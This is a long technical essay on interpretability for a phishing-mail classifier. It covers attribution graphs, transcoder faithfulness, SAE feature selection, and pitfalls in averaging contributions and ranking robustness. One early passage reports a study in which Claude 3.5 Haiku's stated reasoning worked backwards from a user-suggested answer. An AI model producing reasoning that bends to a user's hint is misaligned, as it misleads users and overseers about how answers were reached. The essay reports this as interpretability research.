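| Margin after removing these features from the final state | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Margin with calm wording and the same sender | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Margin with urgent wording and an ordinary sender name | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The first three rows must match because they depend only on the final state and the readout, and the same is true of any probe on that state. A better dictionary or a smaller remainder wouldn't distinguish the models, because the information that separates them is in the earlier layers. Even ablation fails to distinguish them when applied to the final state.

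Arguably, the label is wrong for the sender model, since its "urgent" features respond to the sender. That would make the second premise false instead of the third, but the chart would look the same and the conclusion about urgent wording would still be false. A fraudster could get past the wording model by writing calmly, but would need a new display name to get past the sender model.

Lindsey and colleagues found a real counterpart in Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model reached 0.8 by computing the square root of 64. In another problem, it had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model can't compute that cosine directly, and it appears to have worked backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the suggested answer was changed, the reasoning about the cosine consistently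 ended at the new number, while the square root stayed correct.

The chart still shows that in both filters the urgent-wording features contribute 1.6 logits at the readout, and that without them the margin would be only 0.4. Any complete account of the answer must therefore explain what activated those features. The chart also rules out some accounts, such as one in which the link features alone produce the margin at the readout. It cannot show whether the wording, the sender or something else activated the urgent-wording features.

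### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is an attempt to fill in the steps between the text and the readout. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP layers' outputs instead of reconstructing an activation. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. They then replace the real MLP outputs with these predictions, which gives a "replacement model" made of features that researchers can label.

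For a particular prompt, the researchers also fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their original values and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction was off. The result matches the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. Between features, everything is now linear:

edge from feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The edges into a feature, together with any constant term, add up to its input, just as contributions add up to the margin. If the input is above the feature's threshold, it becomes the activation. For the account-closure feature, with an activation of 6.0, the graphs might look like this:

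| Source of the activation | Wording model | Sender model |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on "your account will close" | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Features for a suspicious sender name | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Error terms | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A good graph could therefore distinguish the two filters without any edits to the email. Lindsey and colleagues give a real example with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help to promote "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from Dallas to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the intervention changed the original model's answer as the graph predicted.

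Ameisen and colleagues found that influence along all paths in the graph predicted the effects of ablations much better than direct contributions did. For pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the earlier feature had on the later one. But part of the agreement in such experiments can be automatic, because the interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and direct effects before that layer are bound to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

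### Limits of the graphs

The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Without the error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than average because it used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire reports a similar figure, 59%, for GPT-2 small.

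The error terms make the match exact, but they have no inputs in the graph, so an analyst can't trace them further back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they absorb whatever the transcoders miss. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the other 39% came from error terms. In another, a prompt with scrambled spelling asked for malicious software, and nearly everything on the scrambled words was error. This could be a problem for a mail filter, since fraudsters also misspell words to avoid detection.

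*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstructing each MLP layer's output from replacing the model as a whole. A replacement should explain the behaviour on its own, and changing something inside it should have the same effect as making that change in the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of such changes in the replacement and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

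Holding the attention patterns fixed is perhaps the most serious limitation for classification. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active after option B, but didn't show why the model chose that option. The choice depended on the attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain. A graph for the phishing email could similarly show that information came from the link without showing why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this limitation by explaining attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adding the results to the graph.

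A transcoder can also produce the right outputs by a different method from the original network's. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a network that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, although the original network treated that input like any other. Memorising the input let the transcoder use fewer active features. Olah presents this result as preliminary. In the toy model, an additional training penalty largely removed the problem.

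*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with several one-step calculations that gave the same result. If this happened with the sender model, the graph might connect the sender's name directly to "Yes" and omit the urgent-wording features in between. It would then identify the evidence correctly but misrepresent how the model used it.

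Finally, people can only read a small part of a graph. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, an earlier method that used SAE features, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) closely examined an 86-node circuit for verb agreement. When everything outside the circuit was set to its average, the model kept only 21% of its performance, measured from a baseline where everything was averaged. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat the graphs as hypotheses to test, which seems right.

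### When one change alters the selection of features

A further problem with graphs built from SAEs is that changing one feature can alter which features the next layer's SAE selects. Many SAEs use a rule called TopK, which keeps the k highest positive feature scores as activations and sets all other activations to zero.

Suppose an SAE keeps two features. Account closure scores 6.0, short deadlines score 4.0 and impatient tone scores 3.9. An analyst removes a feature at the previous layer, which lowers the deadline score to 3.8 and leaves the others alone:

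| Feature | Activation before | Standard graph's prediction | Actual activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account closure | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Short deadlines | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Impatient tone | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |

A standard graph keeps the original selection of features, so it predicts a small change in one feature and does not predict the swap. The swap can also change a category chart. If the deadline feature had contributed +0.4 and the analyst had put impatient tone in another category, replacing the deadline feature with impatient tone would lower the total for urgent wording from +1.6 to +1.2, even though the scores hardly changed.

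*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how often setting one feature to zero changes which features the next SAE selects. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs on small Pythia models, the selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When it changed, the features that entered or left made up 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations, on average.

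Li's solution is to predict every feature's new score and then apply the selection rule again. Li calls the result a "margin graph", where "margin" means a feature's distance from the cutoff, not the difference between two labels' logits. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, reselecting the features reduced the typical error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

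However, better predictions of the features gave worse predictions of the model's output. Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and measured the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms. Over 4,893 interventions, the average errors were:

| Prediction | Average error in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Graph that reselects features | 0.285 |

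This happens because a swap overstates the change in the model's activation. When decoded back into the residual stream, the entering and leaving features typically represented a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real one. The SAE's reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess, but Li's test held that error fixed.

The output test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs. The selection problem depends heavily on the type of SAE, and in a pair that keeps every positive score, features crossing zero accounted for only 5% of the change. Li did not measure the third rule, used in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, which sets a separate threshold for each feature. Activations can also jump at those thresholds, so some version of the problem seems likely.

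Making the change and rerunning the model is simpler for a single email. On a GPU, Li's corrected graph took 3.5 times as long as exact recomputation for a typical set of 48 interventions.

### Removing a whole category

Marks and colleagues provide an early example of testing a category by removing it. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn gender, profession or both. Urgent wording and suspicious links were similarly confounded in the company's mail.

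The researchers used integrated gradients to find 67 features that affected the classifier's answers. They inspected each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women. They set all 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for worst group |
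|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time, so removing the features eliminated most of the classifier's dependence on gender. Retraining on only the original, unbalanced data still brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. For comparison, Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to pick the 55 features that most affected gender predictions. Removing those gave the same accuracy for profession but a lower accuracy for the worst group, 62.9%, so the human judgements were at least as useful as the labels.

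The experiment goes well beyond adding up contributions by showing that the classifier used the removed features, and the balanced biographies provide an independent check that those features carried information about gender. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with SAEs specialised for the subject and improved profession accuracy by a further 1.7%. The additional features explained some of the earlier error, so the original category was probably incomplete. The model was very small, and a chart for a current model would involve far more features.

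Removing a category of features tests whether the model uses them, but not what activated them. Removing the urgent-wording features would lower the margin in the sender model just as it would in the wording model. To tell the two models apart, the mail administrator would also need emails in which wording and sender vary separately, as gender and profession do in the balanced biographies.

### Editing one cue at a time

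Editing the text tests the third and fourth premises more directly. A 2026 blog post, *What gives you away*, used this approach to study what a model infers about its user. The author wrote 48 neutral messages on subjects such as travel and cooking, then changed one kind of cue at a time, such as emojis, slang or spelling, to make 520 pairs of messages. Probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct estimated the user's gender, age, education, socioeconomic status and mood before and after each edit.

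Adding an emoji moved the gender probe's score by an average of 0.62 logits, compared with 0.035 for random edits, which served as a control because any change to a text might move the score a little. Adding the emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Moving the emoji to the middle of the message preserved 89% of the effect, so the effect wasn't mainly due to the emoji's position near the end.

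The experiment also shows why the change in a score matters more than its final value. A neutral message scored +2.75 logits for male, or 94%. "As a dad of three" raised the score to +5.5, and "as a mum of three" lowered it to 0, or 50%. The two phrases had equal and opposite effects, but someone who saw only the 50% might conclude that "mum" had no effect.

These contributions measure a probe's estimate of the user's gender, not the model's answers, so the strong male default might come partly from the probe. In a follow-up, the author asked the model directly for the user's gender after a neutral message, and it chose male 78% of the time, compared with 85% for the probe. In the one example linking the probe to behaviour, an emoji made the model's advice about turbulence focus more on anxiety, and steering the gender representation back towards male removed the change. This suggests that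 the representation can affect answers, but a single example can't show how often it does.

*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) also found that probes could detect user characteristics from hints such as "as a father", then intervened on the corresponding directions to test whether they influence the output. A yes/no classifier needs no probe, because the analyst can record the margin before and after each edit.

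A single edit may not isolate the evidence the analyst has in mind. In *What gives you away*, "My husband and I" made the user seem slightly more male than "My wife and I" did, apparently because the model partly attributed the spouse's gender to the user. "I have a husband" made the user seem female, as expected. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) similarly warn against using one cue, such as a name, to represent a whole social group, because models are sensitive to how a prompt signals that group.

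For the phishing email, the analyst should write several calm versions of the threat and the deadline, keeping the sender, link and layout the same. A second set should change about as many words but stay urgent. If the calm versions lower the margin by around 1.6 and the urgent ones barely change it, the wording activated the features. If neither set changes the margin much, the analyst can restore the original wording and edit the sender's name.

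## What an average contribution describes

Analysts usually run edits and ablations on one email at a time, but a mail administrator probably wants to know how the filter treats email in general. Each category's mean contribution over, say, 1,000 emails is a useful summary, though very different sets of emails can have the same mean.

### Means add up, but medians don't

Suppose the filter gives three emails a margin of 3, each because of a different category:

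| Email | Urgent wording | Links | Formatting | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The category means add up to the mean margin, provided the remainder's mean is included, because adding within each email and then averaging gives the same result as averaging each category and then adding. Similarly, according to *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), the averages of Shapley values over a dataset sum to the model's average output minus a baseline.

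The medians in the table add up to 0, although the median margin is 3. Medians can also add up to more than the median margin. If three inputs had contributions of (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), every margin would be 2, but each category's median would be 1, so the medians would add up to 3. Because the bars in a chart of medians don't necessarily add up to a margin, it would be wrong to turn them into percentages.

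Neither summary describes any of the three emails, because none of them gets 1 logit from every category or 0 from every category.

### Frequency and size

A category's mean contribution is the product of two quantities:

mean contribution = share of emails in which it is active × mean contribution when active

A rare, strong cue and a common, weak one with the same mean can affect the filter's classifications very differently:

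| | Rare, strong cue | Common, weak cue |
|---|---|---|
| Emails in which it is active | 10 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Contribution when active | +5.0 | +0.5 |
| Mean contribution | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Median contribution | 0 | +0.5 |
| Emails flagged if everything else adds up to −2.0 | 10 | 0 |
| Emails flagged if everything else adds up to −0.3 | 10 | 100 |

The weak cue changes either none of the classifications or all of them, depending on the other evidence, while the strong cue changes ten in both cases.

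Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found rare, strong effects in a model that predicts mortality from 79 features of 14,407 people. A standard bar chart of average absolute contributions combines the size of an effect with the number of people it applies to. They instead plotted one dot per person for each feature. The contributions of many medical tests had long tails, so a test with a low average could still be extremely important for a few people. A plot with one dot per email would show any such effects in the mail filter.

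Importance scores for SAE features can hide the same difference. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), a feature active on 74% of inputs scored 1.553 in a sentiment task, and one active on only 5.2% scored 1.289. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) records separately how often a feature is active and its average activation when active. It considers only features that were active at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, because the average activation is unreliable for rarely active features.

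Reporting only the size of a feature's contribution when the feature is active would favour rare cues. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) describes a similar choice for individual words. One score counts how often a word is part of the explanation for a label, which puts rare words near the bottom. Another divides that count by the word's total occurrences, so a word that occurs only once and is part of the explanation gets the maximum score of 1.

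The split into frequency and size also requires a clear definition of "inactive". If the analyst measures the rare cue against its average over these 100 emails, the cue contributes +4.5 to ten emails and −0.5 to the other ninety. Its contribution is then never zero, even though the mean is zero.

### Opposite contributions in different emails

Suppose the known-sender category contributes +2.0 logits to the margin for the half of the emails whose sender looks unfamiliar, and −2.0 for the other half. Its mean contribution is 0, although it moves every margin by 2 logits. *RHALE* (2023) calls this aggregation bias and suggests reporting the standard deviation of the individual effects, here 2.0, along with their average.

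Averaging absolute values also prevents the cancellation, and *φ-Table* (2025) describes this as the common way to summarise Shapley-based explanations over a dataset. However, like an absolute sum within one email, the result has no sign. Reporting the share of emails with a positive contribution, along with the average size of the positive and negative contributions separately, is more informative.

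If a feature of the final state never has negative activations, its direct contributions all have the same sign, so they can't cancel in an average. The total effect of an earlier feature can change sign between emails, since later layers may use the feature differently in each one.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how consistent a feature's effect on the logits is across contexts. They removed the same feature from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts, recorded the change in all the logits each time, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of changes. The average is 1 if all the changes point the same way, and close to 0 if they are unrelated or if half point one way and half the opposite way.

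Few features had effects in a consistent direction. The effects were most scattered for features involved in copying or following rules given in the prompt, probably because the right answer differs between prompts. Yet in one SAE, removing nine of these features together reduced accuracy on a word-labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Averaging signed effects could therefore make important features look unimportant. However, consistency was measured by similarity over the whole vocabulary, so a feature with scattered effects might still move the margin between "Yes" and "No" consistently.

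### Patterns that reverse in subgroups

Suppose the company compares urgent wording's mean contribution in phishing and legitimate emails, and that the emails come in two styles:

| Style | Phishing | Legitimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | +2.5 (10 emails) | +2.0 (90 emails) | +0.5 |
| Personal | +0.7 (90 emails) | +0.2 (10 emails) | +0.5 |
| Both | +0.88 | +1.82 | −0.94 |

Within each style, urgent wording contributes more in phishing emails than in legitimate ones. In the pooled data it contributes much less in phishing emails, because most of the legitimate emails are marketing, which is full of urgent wording. If both styles had equal weight, the mean contributions would be +1.6 for phishing and +1.1 for legitimate email.

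This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) defines as a relationship between two variables that reverses when a population is divided into subgroups. In the related Yule's association paradox, the relationship exists only in the pooled data.

The best-known real example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where 30.35% of women and 44.52% of men were admitted. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) splits the gap of −14.17 percentage points into +14.51 from the numbers of applicants and −28.68 from the numbers admitted. These two contributions add up exactly to the gap, but the explanation comes from the figures for individual departments, which show that men made up most of the applicants to some large departments with high admission rates.

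The analyst needs the pooled means to measure the total effect of urgent wording on the company's mail, and the separate means to find out whether urgent wording helps the filter distinguish fraud from legitimate email of the same style.

*Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in language models. The researchers slightly disturbed either the first or the last third of a model's layers and measured the drop in its accuracy at predicting tokens in worked mathematics solutions and in encyclopedia articles. For each third, they calculated how much more the disturbance reduced accuracy on the mathematics than on the articles, then subtracted the late-layer figure from the early-layer figure. A positive result would suggest that early layers specialise in mathematics.

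| Tokens to predict | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

The positive result came entirely from whitespace, which made up less than a tenth of the tokens in the mathematics text. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at 70% to 91% of positions in that text, regardless of the correct token. Accuracy on actual spaces therefore rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. This gain has little to do with mathematical reasoning. The pooled result was positive in all five models tested, so repeating the experiment on more models would not have revealed the problem.

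In Qwen, the effect on whitespace was so large that a small share of tokens outweighed all the others. The different amounts of whitespace in the two kinds of text were not the main cause, because giving the articles the same mix of tokens as the mathematics text would have reduced the effect only to about +0.021. An analyst should therefore look at each subgroup's result as well as equalising the mix. This pattern isn't quite Simpson's paradox, because the whitespace subgroup agrees with the pooled result.

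Averages can also combine subgroups in which the model works differently. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the connections that GPT-2 small uses to match verbs to subjects in 1,000 prompts. The prompts fell into two groups with different sentence templates, and the important connections hardly overlapped between the groups. Averaging over both groups would produce a list that describes neither. For the mail filter, the contributions for invoices and account warnings are worth comparing before averaging them together.

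### Ratios of averages and averages of ratios

Expressing contributions as shares of the margin makes averages much less stable. Suppose urgent wording contributes +1.0 to each of three emails with margins of 4.0, 2.0 and 0.1. Its shares are 25%, 50% and 1,000%, which average 358%. Lowering the last margin by 0.2 logits, to −0.1, would change the average to −308%.

The mean contribution divided by the mean margin is more stable. It is 1.0 / 2.03, or 49%, in the first case and 51% in the second. This ratio equals the average of the individual shares weighted by each email's margin, so emails with margins near zero have little effect on it.

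The order of averaging and dividing has changed published results. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for completing names recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's margin, calculated as a ratio of averages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, calculated a percentage for each prompt before averaging and got substantially higher results. Some individual prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent.

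Miller and colleagues took the wide spread as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu and colleagues consider such variation mostly harmless. In their experiments, the worst scores usually came from prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero, and the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where the effect was larger. This convincingly explains the extreme values, but it may not explain all of the ordinary variation, since the scores for the middle half of Miller and colleagues' prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points.

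Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of averages, which seems right for most purposes but can also fail. If half of a test set is phishing with a mean margin of +2.0 and the other half is legitimate with a mean margin of −2.0, the overall mean margin is zero and the ratio is undefined. The analyst can calculate the ratio separately for each half or report logits instead.

### Words, emails and campaigns

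The analyst also has to decide what counts as one case. Suppose a dataset contains forty emails of 100 words and one newsletter of 5,000 words. If the analyst averages over words, the newsletter supplies 5,000 of the 9,000 words and outweighs the forty emails combined.

If urgent wording contributes +2.0 logits to each of the 40 short emails and nothing to the newsletter, the total is 80 logits over 9,000 words, or about 0.009 per word. Averaging within each email first, then over all 41 emails, gives about 0.020. Li and colleagues also averaged within each passage first. This changed the pooled effect in their Qwen result by only −0.001, but they were not comparing one very long text with many short ones.

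The mail filter makes one decision per email, so the email is the natural unit. But 500 copies of the same fraudulent message aren't 500 independent examples of how the filter treats fraud. The company should average within each campaign first if it wants to know how the filter handles different kinds of fraud, but count every copy if it wants to estimate the filter's daily workload.

### Outlier dimensions

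An extreme value doesn't always come from an unusual email, because some entries of the final activation vector are extreme on most inputs. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied these entries in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They ran eight models on 50,000 passages and called a dimension an outlier if its median activation was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, out of several thousand.

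Pythia-12b had 36 outlier dimensions. When the model predicted a common token such as "the", they contributed about as much to the token's logit as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. When it predicted "States" instead, they still favoured "the" by about the same amount, roughly 5 logits, but the other dimensions favoured "States" more strongly. The outlier dimensions therefore act much like a constant preference for common tokens. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%.

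Five of the eight models showed this pattern, but a large activation does not necessarily mean a large contribution. In two others, OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the logits summed to almost zero, and removing those dimensions barely affected accuracy.

Using the median over emails instead of the mean would reduce the influence of an unusual email, but not of an outlier dimension, whose median is extreme by definition. Subtracting the average for ordinary mail should work better, since an outlier dimension's contribution is nearly constant. Using the margin instead of a single logit should also help. Macocco and colleagues measured the logits of single tokens, so their results don't show how much of the contribution would remain.

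### Medians as a typical pattern

*Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues, 2013) is an early example of using medians to describe a typical case. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on a label. At each branch of a tree, the proportion of training examples with a given label changes, and the method credits that change to the feature the branch tests. A feature's contribution is the sum of its changes along the case's path, averaged over all trees.

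A class's "standard level" is the median contribution of each feature across the correctly classified training cases of that class. New cases can then be compared with these medians. In a model that classified breast tissue samples as benign or malignant, about 80% of the test samples that it called malignant had contributions very close to the malignant medians.

The model correctly classified two samples as malignant, with 70% and 77% of the votes, but their feature contributions were very different from the medians. Three of the features that are usually most important, including cell area, counted against malignancy, and three features of only moderate general importance offset them. Comparing the samples with the medians was useful because it showed that the model had reached the usual answer through an unusual combination of contributions.

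This works only if most cases resemble the medians. When Palczewska and colleagues clustered the malignant training samples by their contributions, 109 of the 139 fell into one cluster. But the medians for the three emails at the start of this section are zero, and none of the emails resembles them. When there are several typical patterns, Palczewska and colleagues recommend describing each cluster separately. For the mail filter, one cluster might contain emails flagged for their wording and another might contain emails flagged for their links.

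### Choosing a summary

Suppose three categories have these contributions over 100 flagged emails:

| Category | Contributions | Mean | Median | Share of emails with at least +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent wording | +5.0 in 10 emails, 0 in the rest | +0.50 | 0 | 10% |
| Formatting | +1.0 in 45 emails, 0 in the rest | +0.45 | 0 | 45% |
| Links | +0.4 in all 100 emails | +0.40 | +0.4 | 0% |

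Urgent wording has the highest mean contribution, and links have the highest median. The mean is the right summary for a claim about the total, such as "urgent wording contributed the most over all these emails". But urgent wording's total comes from only ten emails, and leaving out a few of them would change the ranking. The median is suited to a claim about the typical email, in which only links contribute anything.

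To describe how many emails a category affects, the analyst should report the share of cases. That share depends on the threshold, which the analyst should choose before looking at the results. With a threshold of +0.3, the share for links would rise from 0% to 100%. To find how many emails the filter would stop flagging without a category, the analyst should remove the category from each email and count how often the margin changes sign.

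## Checking whether a few cases produce the pattern

An average over many emails can depend almost entirely on a few of them. Suppose an analyst measures two categories of evidence in 100 emails:

| Category | Contribution in 96 emails | Contribution in the other 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent wording | +0.05 | +12 | +0.528 |
| Links | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.400 |

Urgent wording has a higher mean contribution than links, but four emails supply 48 of its 52.8 logits, or 91%. In each of the other 96 emails, links contribute eight times as much as urgent wording. The mean describes the total correctly, but a mail administrator who read only "the filter relies more on urgent wording than on links" would misunderstand how the filter treats nearly every email.

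### Plots, medians and trimmed means

The simplest check is to plot each email as a dot. The chart would show a pile of dots at 0.05 and four dots at 12. Identical values overlap, so the analyst should spread the dots out slightly or use a histogram.

With hundreds of categories, nobody will look at every plot, but a few numbers alongside the average can serve instead. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports an average error of 0.69 logits across its 8,009 reconstructed margins, with a 95th percentile of 2.34 and a maximum of 10.4. The maximum is worth including even though it depends on a single case, because the 95th percentile can miss rare cases. In the 100 emails, the 95th percentile for urgent wording is 0.05 because the unusual emails make up only 4% of the data.

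The median contribution of urgent wording is also 0.05. Medians of several categories don't add up to the median margin, but they are useful here for comparing one category with another. A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It drops the same number of values, g, from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2g)

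A 10% trimmed mean drops the ten lowest and ten highest of the 100 values. All four unusual emails are among the ten highest, so the trimmed mean excludes them and is 0.05. For links, the median and trimmed mean are both 0.40, so both summaries reverse the ranking.

The ranking depends on the percentage trimmed. Dropping 1% from each end removes only one of the unusual emails and gives urgent wording 0.416, which still puts it first. Dropping 2% gives 0.299, which puts it second. An analyst who tried several percentages could choose either ranking.

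### Leaving out one email, then two

Medians and trimmed means show that the ranking depends on the extremes, but not how many emails it depends on. To find out, the analyst can leave emails out and recalculate the mean. If the analyst removes k emails,

new mean = (n × old mean − sum of the removed values) / (n − k)

| Unusual emails removed | Mean for urgent wording | Mean for links | Ranked first |
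|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.528 | 0.400 | Urgent wording |
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.400 | Urgent wording |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.400 | Links |
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.400 | Links |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.400 | Links |

The ranking passes the common check of leaving out one email at a time, because at least three unusual emails always remain and keep urgent wording in first place. Removing two of the unusual emails reverses the ranking.

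Statisticians call this masking. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes it as one outlier hiding the effect of another. Masking also affects rules that flag values far from the mean, because outliers increase the standard deviation used to judge them. If only one email in the dataset had a contribution of 12, it would be 9.9 standard deviations above the mean. With four such emails, each would be 4.9 above it. With ten, each would be 2.98 above it, and a rule that flags anything beyond three standard deviations would flag none of them.

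The opposite error is swamping, in which influential cases make ordinary ones look unusual. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) tested a leave-one-out method on simulated data with several influential points. The method missed many of them, and in some settings it flagged nearly all the ordinary points.

### The smallest set that reverses a ranking

Testing every pair of emails, then every group of three, and so on, soon takes too long to be practical. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that a dataset of 400 cases has more than a billion subsets of four. If each analysis took one second, testing them all would take over 33 years.

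Their alternative gives every case a weight of 1 and treats removal as lowering that weight to 0. The influence of a case is the rate at which the result changes with its weight, so

result after removing a set ≈ original result − sum of the influences of the removed cases

The analyst sorts the cases by influence and removes the most influential ones until the predicted result changes sign. Because the prediction is approximate, the analyst then repeats the analysis without those cases. If the sign does change, removing a set of this size is enough to reverse the conclusion, although a smaller set might also be enough.

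For the 100 emails, the result is the lead of urgent wording over links, 0.528 − 0.400 = 0.128. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two contributions in email i. Its influence is then

influence of email i = (dᵢ − 0.128) / 100

Each of the four unusual emails has a dᵢ of 11.6 and an influence of about 0.115. Removing one should therefore reduce the lead to 0.013, and removing two should reduce it to −0.101. The exact figures are 0.012 and −0.106. Reversing the lead therefore requires removing at least two emails, or 2% of the data.

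A difference between two means doesn't really need the approximation, because removing the k largest differences always lowers it the most. The approximation is more useful for results such as probe weights, where removing a case means refitting the probe. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene data, notes that the approximation is most accurate when few cases are removed. It becomes unreliable when many cases must be removed to change a conclusion, but such a conclusion is not very fragile.

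Broderick and colleagues applied the method to well-known economic studies. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing a single observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated average effect on household profit. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data changed the sign of the effect on some health outcomes. Other results held when they removed 5% or even 10% of the data.

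Judging a result by the worst possible removal is reasonable because data often go missing for a reason, and future data differ from past data in systematic ways. If the company lost two of the 100 emails at random, the chance that both came from the unusual four would be only about 0.1%. But a new filter at the company's internet provider might block exactly the kind of fraud that those four emails represent. Broderick and colleagues similarly justify their method by pointing out that the people a policy affects are never quite the people in the study.

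Removing a few cases can reverse a ranking even when none of them is an outlier. Suppose urgent wording contributes 1.0 more than links in 51 emails and 1.0 less in 49. None of these emails is unusual, but removing three of the 51 reverses the ranking. Trimming 10% from each end leaves 41 emails against 39, and removing three of the 41 still reverses it. Broderick and colleagues found that trimming outliers did not necessarily make a study of cash transfers less sensitive to removing a few cases. This sensitivity depends on the size of the average difference relative to the spread of the individual cases.

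### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, used this method to test rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two models to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry then gives each language model i a score θᵢ such that

P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

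The difference between two scores is therefore the log-odds that one model beats the other, just as the mail filter's margin is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". The researchers calculated how much each vote influenced the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted all the scores. They began with the models whose scores were closest.

On historical Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes was enough to put a different model first. The table shows how many votes or games they had to remove to change first place in several datasets, including one from basketball:

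| Dataset | Removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
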